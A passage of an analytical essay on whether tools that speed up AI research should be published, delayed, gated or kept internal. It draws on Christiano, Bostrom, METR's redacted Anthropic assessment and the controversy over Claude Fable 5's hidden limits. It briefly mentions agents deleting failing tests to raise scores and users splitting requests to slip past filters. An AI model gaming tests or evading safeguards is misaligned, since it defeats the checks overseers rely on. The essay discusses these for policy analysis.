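Much of this disagreement is about how science advances. Secrecy protects more when progress depends on a few compact insights, because a small group can find them in private and a single leak can do great harm. It protects less, and has greater drawbacks, when progress depends on many people making small improvements. Science has advanced in both ways. Claude Shannon seems to have worked out the core of information theory well before anyone else was close, while several groups were on the way to the transistor.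 So far, advances in programming tools look more like the transistor. For example, the rewrites that improved the research agent AIDE² were sensible engineering that other teams could have thought of.

A compromise is for a researcher to keep quiet about an idea that others will have to discover anyway on the way to more powerful AI. The world loses little if the idea is wrong, and if it is right, somebody else will eventually publish it and the researcher can then discuss it freely.

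### A sorting procedure

A developer can go through the following steps in an afternoon, preferably with a colleague who did not build the tool.

1. List the parts separately. They include the general idea, the result and its size, the full method, the code and prompts, the data, any trained weights and the team's way of working.
2. For each part, write down what a capable reader could do with it next week that they cannot do today. "Speed up AI" is too vague. "Run twice as many training experiments on the same computers" is a claim that a colleague can dispute.
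3. Look for each part in papers and public code, including under other names. A method in a forgotten paper is less available than one in a popular software library, so a simple yes or no is not enough. How soon others would find it on their own is a separate estimate.
4. Consider what readers could work out from several parts together. A result and one example prompt may give away the whole method.
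5. Test the part that seems most hazardous on a new task and against the best published alternative.
6. Decide what to do with each part and set a date to reconsider.

For the imagined agent, the answers might look like this:

| Part | What a reader could do next week | Already public? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping bad runs early | Nothing new | Yes | Publish |
| Having a language model predict the outcome | Build a rough version, if they thought it worth trying | Partly | Hold back for now |
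| The news that this halves the compute | Choose this idea over 19 others | No | Hold back |
| Code and prompts | Use the tool at once | No | Hold back |
| Records of 4,000 runs | Tune a predictor without paying for the runs | No | Hold back |
| Overnight routine | Copy it | Yes | Publish |

If the programmers have to reveal the result, perhaps to raise money, they should go through the table again. Once the method and the result are out, withholding the code delays a competent team by only about a week, but the records may still be worth protecting. For parts that give readers nothing new, the programmers can follow Bostrom, who thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing.

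The fifth step is needed because people tend to overrate their own ideas. MIRI board member Anna Salamon wrote that before MIRI released logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, it tried "paranoidly" to make sure the theory was not dangerous. Yet the theory involved no practical engineering, and Soares wrote in the same document that machine learning researchers were not using it. Someone who is too worried about an idea to test it may go on believing for years that it is powerful. Testing also carries a risk, because an experiment to test whether a tool speeds up AI research is itself AI research, so it should be small and stay private until the result is clear.

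The opposite danger is drawing attention to the secret. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression make people curious, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A developer who announces that a tool is "too dangerous to release" tells everyone that the tool works and is important.

MIRI's new rule made the news too. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called it the most extreme reaction to such worries that the outlet had seen. The coverage probably did little harm, because MIRI had described only the broad themes of its research and had no striking result for anyone to copy.

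Conjecture told its staff not to volunteer that they were working on anything hazardous, but to admit that a secrecy policy existed if someone asked directly. One reader suggested preparing such answers in advance and having colleagues check them, since people who improvise can reveal more than they intend. Hiding which project is hazardous is easier for an organization with many projects than for the two programmers. If they refuse to talk about their only project, everyone will know they consider it dangerous, so they would do better to decide what they can say about it before anyone asks.

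## Arguments for secrecy and for openness

People who are equally worried about the dangers of self-improving AI disagree about openness. Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody has measured well, such as how long a secret lasts and how its owner uses the lead it provides.

### Time now and time later

One argument for secrecy is that withholding a tool that speeds up AI research gives safety researchers and lawmakers more time to prepare. This assumes that they use the time and that faster progress later doesn't cancel out the delay.

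Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned the second assumption in 2023 while writing about language-model agents. The evaluation team that later became METR had asked him to write on the subject, but he spoke only for himself. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger models. Christiano argued that if they spent only millions on turning those models into agents, easy improvements would accumulate unused, and a small investment could later make AI much more capable. He called this an "overhang". Developing agents early, he argued, would mean making the easy improvements while the models were still weak.

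He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day of time later on, and he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day reasonable. He also thought later days were more valuable, because he expected more and better research on the risks as AI became more capable. If the speedup gives back half a day, the exchange is worthwhile if a later day is worth more than two days now. The threshold falls to slightly more than 1.1 days if it gives back 0.9 of a day, and the exchange is never worthwhile if it gives back nothing.

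Christiano advised against trying to build better agents for the sake of safety, but he wanted researchers to share what they knew about agents, including test results, strengths and weaknesses, and any design details that were hard to separate from the results. He thought most of the risk over the next few years came from the possibility that AI would take people by surprise. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI. His argument therefore supports publishing measurements of a programming tool much more strongly than publishing the tool.

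Critics replied that work on agents would also teach companies how to build better ones, so a day gained now might lead to further gains instead of shrinking. One pointed out that Christiano's argument assumes people would survive the next big jump in capability. Another worried that companies would compete for the best test score, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task without naming the model.

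Christiano also thought agents made of steps people can read were safer than larger models with the same abilities. A critic expected companies to train agents on whole tasks by trial and error instead, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. Much of the recent progress in coding has come from roughly that kind of training, so this part of Christiano's case is weaker than it was in 2023.

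The overhang argument has also weakened, by Christiano's own reasoning. He expected speeding up a neglected field to give back the most time, and speeding up a heavily funded one to give back little or even a negative amount. Agents are no longer neglected, since the leading companies sell them and use them to write most of their own code. A better agent released today probably gives back less than half a day, although a neglected kind of tool might still give back more.

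A developer can test for an overhang by running an old model in a new scaffold. If the model does far better than it did with the scaffold used when it was released, large improvements were already possible then. The AIDE² experiment was a small test of this kind. Its rewritten scaffold produced a real gain but did not reveal a large overhang.

Christiano's point about surprise has held up better. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's estimate was about twofold. If specialists were that far off, lawmakers are unlikely to have been better prepared. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because people inside the companies had long been warning about this publicly. But outsiders had no good way to tell those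 warnings from marketing.

### Releases that nobody can take back

A developer can release a withheld tool later but can't withdraw code that has already been published. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even when a release looks beneficial on average.

Suppose a developer thinks releasing a tool has a 70% chance of doing good, worth 10 points, and a 30% chance of doing harm, worth minus 20. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1 point. If six months of testing would show whether the release would do harm, and the delay reduces the benefit by a fifth, waiting is worth 0.7 × 8, or 5.6 points, because the developer would cancel a harmful release. But if the developer learns nothing from the testing, waiting only reduces the benefit. Waiting also prevents no harm if another group publishes an equivalent tool in the meantime.

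The computer scientist Jeff Clune helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine and recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he argues that someone will inevitably build such AI, so people who care about safety should be among the builders. He also expects the benefits, such as cures for diseases and an end to poverty, to outweigh the risks.

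His third argument is that self-improving methods can make AI safer. He and others at his company have worked on programs that automatically search for weaknesses in AI models. One of them, Rainbow Teaming, generates many different prompts designed to make a model misbehave, so that developers can find and correct the faults. This is a real use of the technology, but it isn't evidence that the same methods help safety more than they help capability.

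Clune says at the start of his essay that he has a financial stake in its conclusion. The stake does not make him wrong, but his argument from inevitability has gaps. An inevitable development can still arrive five years sooner or later, and safety researchers may need those years. If many talented people join the field because they think the result is inevitable, they also help to make it so. Clune promises that his company will put safety first and expand its safety work "as needed", but he names no result that would make the company stop.

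Clune's argument also supports building the technology more than publishing it. If careful people need to build it first, giving it to everyone else, including the careless, would undermine that goal. A developer who agrees with Clune that the technology is inevitable could therefore still keep the code private.

How much it matters that a tool is inevitable depends on how long others would take to build it without help. The announcement of AlphaEvolve seems to have shortened that time a great deal.

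### Races and the concentration of power

Openness may also make AI companies race. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom distinguishes between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects greater openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. He worries mainly that, around the arrival of very advanced AI, openness about code and science could leave the leading developer with too small a lead to be careful.

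A developer that is twelve months ahead can spend eight months on safety tests and still finish first. If its publications have helped competitors cut that lead to three months, the same tests would put it five months behind. Bostrom worries that, to win, a developer might then have to give up every safety method that takes time or limits performance.

He thinks openness about safety measures and goals is probably good in both the short and long term. He is less sure about openness about capabilities, which might also intensify a race. Christiano thought information about capabilities was among the most useful things to share. Both effects are plausible, so it matters whether competitors or governments respond faster. Programmers had a working copy of AlphaEvolve six days after its announcement. A British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment 22 days after METR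 published it. The comparison is crude, because writing a letter and copying a program are very different tasks, but it suggests that news of a specific method helps competitors sooner than it helps governments.

Bostrom's conclusions also depend on whose welfare counts. People alive today may gain a great deal from getting advanced AI sooner, since some will otherwise die before it can help them. For future generations, a good outcome matters much more than getting the technology ten years earlier.

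A lead in AI makes the world safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that the public should not rely on that. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. If a company develops it in secret, he argues, only a few insiders can notice that they are losing control of it, and outside experts cannot help. The same few people could also gain enormous power over everyone else.

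This objection applies to programming tools even before AGI. A company that withholds its best tool can still use it, and its own research may even speed up, because the computers that would have served customers can run experiments instead. Secrecy then slows competitors without slowing the fastest developer. Withholding a tool may also be as irreversible as releasing it, if it gives one company a permanent lead.

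*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about these risks, conducted in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make all other AI risks worse. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI would advance faster than people could adapt. Six mentioned the concentration of power.

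The study gives two figures for how many researchers expected companies to keep such systems to themselves. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve them increasingly for internal use. In the detailed results, which cover the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep the systems internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The study does not explain the difference, but the higher figure may include people who expected companies to sell weaker versions and keep the best ones.

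The researchers gave these reasons:

| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 |
| Internal use | Too little computing power to serve customers as well | 10 |
| Internal use | Security and fear that the technology would spread | 6 |
| Public release | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Public release | Government intervention | 7 |
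| Public release | Business model and company culture | 6 |
| Public release | Outside customers have expertise the company lacks | 4 |
| Public release | Secrets leak anyway | 3 |

Researchers mentioned competition twice as often as security. Some of the security concerns were also partly commercial, such as the fear of distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. One researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make selling access to customers a poor use of the computers. A startup founder disagreed, because companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and investors want growing revenue.

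These views come from a small group of 25 people. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they did not choose at random, and those who agreed to talk may worry more than those who declined. One researcher, working alone, sorted the answers into themes, and a language model helped classify people's positions. The academics were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than the company researchers. Still, the group included critics of the idea, and only two people clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

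Almost all the researchers favoured some form of transparency, including compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research. They were divided over fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. A company can report what its tool does without releasing the tool, so those who fear a race and those who fear concentrated power could both support such reports.

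### When publication helps defenders

In computer security, researchers often publish the flaws they find in software. The software's maker then writes a patch, users install it, and attackers can no longer exploit the flaw. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examine whether this reasoning carries over to AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argue that publication can help both those who want to misuse knowledge and those who want to prevent misuse, and that the balance depends on several factors:

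- whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication
- how well attackers and defenders can understand and apply it
- how many more people will look for a solution once they know of the problem
- whether an effective solution exists
- how difficult it is to get everyone to adopt it

When software has a flaw, its maker can often write one patch and send it to millions of computers. No similar fix can protect people from a program that writes convincing propaganda. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed the conclusions of computer security without checking that the same conditions applied.

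Their framework needs adjusting for a tool whose danger is that it speeds up AI research in general, because there is no attacker. We can put everyone who makes AI more capable on one side and everyone who tries to keep it safe or prepare for it on the other, though many people would be on both.

With that change, most of the factors weigh against publishing the code. Companies with large computing clusters can use the tool more fully than a small safety group can. Much of their work also has a clear measure of success, such as training time, which suits an automated tool. Publication may attract more people to safety research, but there is no ready fix for the risks of faster progress. The closest would be a reliable way to control much more capable AI, which nobody has yet. Every leading company would then have to adopt it, even if it made their models slower or more expensive. The first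 factor can still outweigh the others, because publication does little harm if everyone is about to have an equivalent tool.

Publishing other parts of the same work has different effects. Suppose a developer discovers that programming agents sometimes raise their test scores by deleting the tests that fail. Publishing this resembles reporting a software flaw. Other developers can check their own agents and protect the test files, and the news hardly helps anyone build a stronger model. A measurement of how much a tool speeds up research is an intermediate case, because publishing it helps governments prepare but also shows competitors that the approach is worth copying, especially if the method is public.

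The framework only compares misuse with protection against misuse, so it leaves out the tool's value to people who write medical or accounting software. It also doesn't account for timing, including the preparation time that lawmakers lose.

### The redactions in METR's assessment

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a recent example of how secrecy limits what outsiders can learn. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the key evidence behind them.

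METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. The evaluators had seen data on how Anthropic trains its models, how much computing power each kind of training uses, how unreleased models perform and what the company forecasts for a future model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

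Readers know that METR found no obvious bottleneck ahead, but they can't check how it reached that conclusion. This is a serious loss, because Whitfill and Wu could not settle with the data they had whether computing power will hold research back, and Anthropic's internal records might have helped.

METR says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations are very uncertain about what it shows overall. Outside experts might have interpreted the evidence differently from METR, which makes the redactions more harmful.

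Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked about the redactions on November 27. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the information was also "highly commercially sensitive". She declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

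Both reasons may be sincere, but they are difficult to tell apart because anything that helps a competitor build better AI sooner is a commercial secret and, to people who fear faster AI progress, also a hazard. A company that cared only about profit might have removed the same passages as one that cared only about safety. Learning more about the motive requires cases where the two reasons lead to different decisions.

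Some figures are awkward for a company but of little use to its competitors. Brinsa reported one example, a private August estimate that Anthropic's research had sped up by a factor of just under two. The estimate contains no training method. It might encourage competitors to automate more of their own research, but they were already doing so. The safety reason for withholding it was therefore weak, and the public had good reason to want it.

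A company could also disclose material to someone who does not build AI. In Byrne (2026), a letter sent the same day as White's, the committee's chair asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that Anthropic might have reason not to publish the material, but argued that the company could still show it to a committee in private. He added that the company's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety.

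A parliamentary committee would not use the report to speed up AI research, so the stated safety reason for withholding it applies only if the report leaks. That risk is real and grows with every reader. But a leak would also harm Anthropic commercially, so even if the company refused to share the report in confidence, outsiders could not tell whether safety or commercial interest mattered more.

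Some evidence also favours the company. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and allowed it to publish conclusions that could lead to stricter regulation. White writes that the company broadly agrees with those conclusions. She also points to proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that wanted only to stay ahead would have little reason to ask for a limit on its own research, unless it expected the limit to hold back its competitors more. However, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and some investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast.

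Arguments for openness deserve the same suspicion, because companies can also have selfish reasons to publish. A company that is behind can gain by giving away what the leader sells, and a startup that publishes impressive code attracts staff and investors. Both can say they are sharing the benefits of AI with everyone. As with secrecy, the motive does not determine the effect, and a release made for selfish reasons may still help safety researchers.

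Whatever the motive, the redactions slow down only Anthropic's competitors and don't affect the acceleration that METR measured inside Anthropic. People who think Anthropic is more careful than its competitors may welcome that, but those who fear rapid progress at any company will find the safety argument incomplete unless Anthropic also limits its own use of the tools.

Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He wants Congress to see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the evidence this time, but other companies might then refuse to give evaluators access, or keep fewer written records of how fast their research is going.

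Anthropic could also publish the evidence later. Training methods go out of date quickly, so much of what would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in two years. Delayed publication would still let readers check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly. White writes that Anthropic continues to assess the trade-off, but she gives no date for publishing any of the missing material.

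## Forms of release between open and secret

A developer who wants to limit what a programming tool does for AI research can choose among several forms of release. They differ in who can use the tool and in whether the developer can change course later. From least to most restrictive, they are:

| Form of release | Who can use the tool | Can the developer stop them later? |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone with a suitable computer | No |
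| Delay | Nobody outside at first, then anyone | Only before the release date |
| Staged release | Anyone, but at first only weaker versions | Only for versions not yet out |
| Structured access | Customers of a service the developer runs | Yes |
| Vetted access | People and organizations the developer approves | Yes |
| Blocking some uses | Customers, except for certain tasks | Yes |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Yes, unless someone steals it |
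| No use at all | Nobody | There is nothing to stop |

The order is approximate, since blocking one rare use can be less restrictive than vetting every user. Developers also combine these forms. For example, Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to any customer but blocks some uses, and gives approved users a version with fewer blocks.

### Open release, delay and stages

Open release means publishing the code, and the weights if there are any, for anyone to download. The developer can't become a gatekeeper, and outsiders can inspect the tool, repair it and keep using it after the developer loses interest. But the developer also gives up all control over the tool. If the agent contains a rule against editing code that trains AI models, anyone can delete the rule. A licence can forbid such work, but people can ignore it, and the developer would have to discover a violation inside a private company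 before going to court. If the tool later turns out to be stronger than the developer thought, the copies already downloaded can't be recalled.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. When a hacking tool is delayed, software makers can patch the holes it would find. A tool that speeds up AI research doesn't point to specific repairs like these, but its developer can test it further, let safety researchers use it first, or tell a government what is coming. Meanwhile users go without the tool, and another group may publish an equivalent, making the delay pointless. A delay without an end date can also become permanent secrecy without anyone deciding that it should, so the developer should write down at the start what has to happen before release.

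In a staged release, the developer publishes weaker versions first and watches for harm before publishing stronger ones. The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019. The company published a paper about it but held back the largest version, the training code and the training data, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It then released four sizes over nine months:

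| Date in 2019 | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August 20 | 774 million |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion |

Other people trained their own full-size versions of GPT-2 before the last stage. In June, Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later the head of Conjecture, said he had trained one. He planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and others. On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI said that month that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

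When OpenAI released the largest model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the largest model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI's detector recognized the largest model's text about 95% of the time, a rate the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

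By August, the staged release had failed to contain the model, since anyone could download Gokaslan and Cohen's copy. It was more useful for learning, because it gave OpenAI and its partners months to study smaller versions. The lack of misuse doesn't show that the caution helped, since the stages may have discouraged abuse or GPT-2 may not have been very dangerous. The survey slightly supports the second explanation, because the final version's text was hardly more convincing than the previous version's.

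A programming tool is harder to release in stages. OpenAI could watch for spam and fake news because they reach the public, but if a company's researchers become 20% faster, nobody outside may notice for a year. It is also difficult to publish a weaker version that stays weak. Users can easily extend a scaffold that runs one agent at a time to run a hundred, and most scaffolds improve without other changes when the user connects a better language model. Staging makes more sense for a tool with its own trained weights, because users can't turn a small model into a large one by editing code.

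### Access through a service

With structured access, the tool runs on the developer's computers and users send it requests. Users can't copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the developer can keep records, limit how much each customer uses, and close accounts. Usage limits are particularly relevant to AI research because large companies gain most by running thousands of agents at once. A cap of ten agents per customer would restrict them far more than it would restrict a student.

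Running a service costs money, and users have to trust the developer with their code. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 came with a requirement that Anthropic keep users' data for 30 days. Customers can also lose access suddenly. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, users lost access to both models on June 12, 2026, three days after the launch, following a US government export-control directive. Anthropic has since restored Fable 5. Such an interruption would have been impossible if the weights had been downloadable. Whether that would have been an advantage or a drawback depends on whether the government was right to issue the directive.

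Offering a tool as a service does little to slow AI research if AI researchers can subscribe. Customers can also open several accounts to get around a cap, or train their own model on the service's answers. A developer working alone, whose tool is only a scaffold around someone else's language model, would also have to pay for every user's requests or charge for them, and a competent user might prefer to rebuild the scaffold.

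### Vetted users and Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also limit access to users it chooses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, describes the model as the company's most capable at the time, scoring much higher than earlier models on many benchmarks. Anthropic did not offer it to the public, citing the risk of hacking. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company considered such models too dangerous to release because they were so much better at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave access to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending critical software.

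Anthropic's own tests and staff survey suggested that Mythos Preview was also very useful for AI research. So restricting it to protect computer systems also kept a strong research tool from most of Anthropic's competitors, whether or not the company wanted that. The case shows that a company can hold back a finished model for months, but it is poor evidence that a company would do so for fear of faster AI research.

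Vetting users works better for hacking tools than it would for tools that speed up AI research. A company that maintains an operating system has an obvious defensive use for a tool that finds holes in it, and its identity is easy to check. In AI research, the applicants with the best credentials are often the ones who would speed up the field the most, so vetting would have to depend on what people plan to do, which they can misstate or change later. Vetting also favours established institutions over unknown researchers. Every approved user is another person who could share the password.

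It can still limit the speedup to safety research, which the other forms can't do. In the earlier example of a tool that helps safety research more than other AI research, safety researchers gained about 15 days over half a year. If only they had the tool, the gain would rise to about 18 days and other AI research wouldn't speed up. A small developer could do this informally by giving the tool to five people whose work they know. But the gain is small and lasts only while those five keep the tool to themselves and use it for safety work.

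### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which went to vetted partners, but more safeguards, which a 319-page system card described. Automatic filters passed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. They did this for requests about hacking, many requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model through its answers.

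Another safeguard targeted "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. The card's examples were designing AI chips, building systems that spread training over many computers, and writing software for pretraining, the first and largest part of a model's training. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, rather than hand them over to another model, but it would answer less effectively, and users would not see that anything had changed. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

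The original card, as quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* from the newsletter Interconnects, listed three ways of doing this. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before the model read it, use steering vectors to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, or lightly retrain the model by adjusting a small number of weights. Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

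Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a safety reason. The company worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was uncertain how serious the danger was. In particular, it feared helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also stop people who ignore the terms.

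The same document concludes that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and had not led to a sustained doubling of the company's pace. Anthropic therefore restricted AI research by outsiders before it believed its own threshold for AI research applied. A tool can be worth limiting before it doubles a company's pace, so this isn't a contradiction, but it suggests the threshold was too high to guide decisions about release. Mowshowitz also noticed the tension.

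Mowshowitz suggests a reason for the secrecy. If a filter is visible, people can see which requests it catches and reword theirs until they get through. The developer then has to broaden the filter, which catches more innocent users, whereas a hidden filter can stay narrow. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had every right to keep competitors from using its model to build their own, but that hiding the limits was a serious mistake. Even if the limits affected only 0.03% of requests, far more users would wonder about every odd answer. He considered a visible switch to a weaker model less harmful, even if it happened in ten times as many cases.

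The damage would have been greatest in research. If a safety researcher asked the tool to implement a new training method and got a subtly worse version, the experiment could fail and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work. A visible refusal would only have delayed the researcher by an afternoon. Hidden limits would also undermine any trial of the kind described earlier, because a team comparing two tools couldn't tell a weak model from a strong one with hidden limits.

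### The reactions and the reversal

Within hours, researchers were protesting on social media. Goldman collected four of the best-known objections:

- Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden removal of access to the best models for his work "appalling", and Anthropic's position anti-science and therefore anti-safety.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". He wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolies.
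- Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would go on using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so AI would still advance and power would become less balanced.
- Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, expected the limits to hold back AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. He thought that concentrating such abilities slows science and does more harm than good.

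Some of the objections would apply even without the secrecy. In his Interconnects article, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, even if they were frustrating, and asked why the company didn't have one for AI research. A visible filter answers much of that complaint, but not Howard's, which is about who may use the model. Neyshabur's examples go beyond what the card described, since medical AI is not frontier language-model development. However, Fable's separate biology filter does catch a large share of questions about drug design. Ball's point is that the hidden method made it harder for the public to believe Anthropic's claim that it was slowing competitors for the sake of safety.

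Anthropic reversed the decision on June 10, a day after the launch. It apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters, as one would expect from Mowshowitz's explanation. The system card's changelog records the new policy on June 11. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to an Opus model and the user is notified. Programmers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, and can have another model answer instead. The revised card no longer contains the 0.03% estimate.

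Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic also gave another reason, which was to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs on them. Anthropic gave the example of someone using Claude to optimize chips from an adversary country. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

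### Whether the limits survive, and what they achieve

The later versions of the model still have the limits, though a reader could easily miss them. The introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, mentions only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields. But the company's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, says that Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all check for a narrow set of frontier development tasks. The page names systems for distributed training, the design of AI chips, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. Flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 5.

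The official reason has become more commercial. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, describes the category as help with developing competing AI models, which the company's terms restrict, and doesn't mention safety there. The guide says that harmless machine learning work can also trigger a refusal. Anthropic charges for these refusals even when the user gets no output, to make large-scale attempts to get around the filters more expensive. This partly addresses the problem of visible filters, because someone who tries a thousand wordings has to pay for all of them, but some people who are refused by mistake also have to pay.

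Such mistakes are hard to avoid when the activity is rare. A filter might catch 90% of requests that concern frontier development and wrongly flag one in 1,000 of the others. If one request in 10,000 concerned frontier development, then out of a million requests the filter would flag 90 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Only about 8% of the flagged requests would be ones the company wanted to stop. Anthropic says that this category had one of its lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026, but it has not published the figure.

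Determined users can also get past filters. Mowshowitz reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking safeguards, it needed a few hours to get one forbidden answer and two days to get the model to carry out longer tasks. The filter for AI development has an additional weakness, because much of the code for training a large model looks like any other code for moving data between computers. A team can split the project into ordinary-looking parts and ask for them separately.

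Even a perfect filter would only make people use the next best tool, so it would remove at most Fable's advantage over Opus or another company's best model. The filter also allows most AI research by design. Using Fable to rewrite a research agent's scaffold, or to run hundreds of experiments on a small model, probably falls outside the categories that Anthropic names.

Blocking uses is therefore most helpful when the hazardous task is easy to recognize and few other tools can do it. Chip design may fit that description better than programming for AI in general. People with a good reason to do the blocked work also need a way to apply for access. Anthropic has verification programmes for biology and cybersecurity, and its help page mentions plans to allow more research in both fields, but no such plan for AI research. So a safety researcher who has to train large models gets the same refusal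 as a competitor.

### Internal use and Howard's proposal

A developer who keeps a tool for internal use prevents outsiders from using it, as long as nobody steals or leaks it. But the public loses the tool's benefits, the developer loses the income from selling it, and power may become more concentrated. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that, if rapid self-improvement to catastrophic abilities becomes possible, companies be able to stop outsiders, their own employees and AI systems from stealing critical software. This may be hard, partly because an agent that writes a company's code may have access to much of what it would need to copy.

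Restricting a tool to internal use also lets any cycle of self-improvement continue inside the company. Howard proposed the reverse, that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research but let all others use it. In a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, he argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance.

A simple example with invented numbers shows what the rule would do. It measures progress in months of ordinary research. The leading company is six months ahead of its rival and 12 months short of a dangerous level of ability. A company using the best AI model does 1.5 months of research per calendar month, and one using the next best does 1.2.

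| Who uses the best model for research | Months until a company reaches the dangerous level | Leader's remaining lead, in months of research |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 8 | 8.4 |
| Both companies | 8 | 6 |
| Only the rival (Howard's rule) | 10 | 3 |

The frontier still advances under Howard's rule, because the leader can continue with older tools. But it advances more slowly than under either alternative, and power is more evenly spread. His objection to Anthropic's policy holds up on both points. However, his rule gives the leader less time to spend on safety before the rival catches up.

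The benefit also depends on the leader staying ahead. A rival one month behind would catch up after little more than three months. It would then have to stop using its own best model, the former leader could start using it, and the two would take turns advancing the frontier. Stronger tools make this happen sooner. If the best model allowed three months of research per month and the next best 1.5, the rival would make up the whole six months in four months.

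The rule would also be hard to enforce. Outsiders can't see which model a company's researchers use. A company could avoid the top of the rankings by not releasing its best model, which would defeat the rule's purpose. When two models are nearly equal, the companies would argue about which ranks first. Howard's idea works better as a test of sincerity. A company that says faster AI research is dangerous should be willing to accept some of the slowdown itself.

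### The 14-day wait

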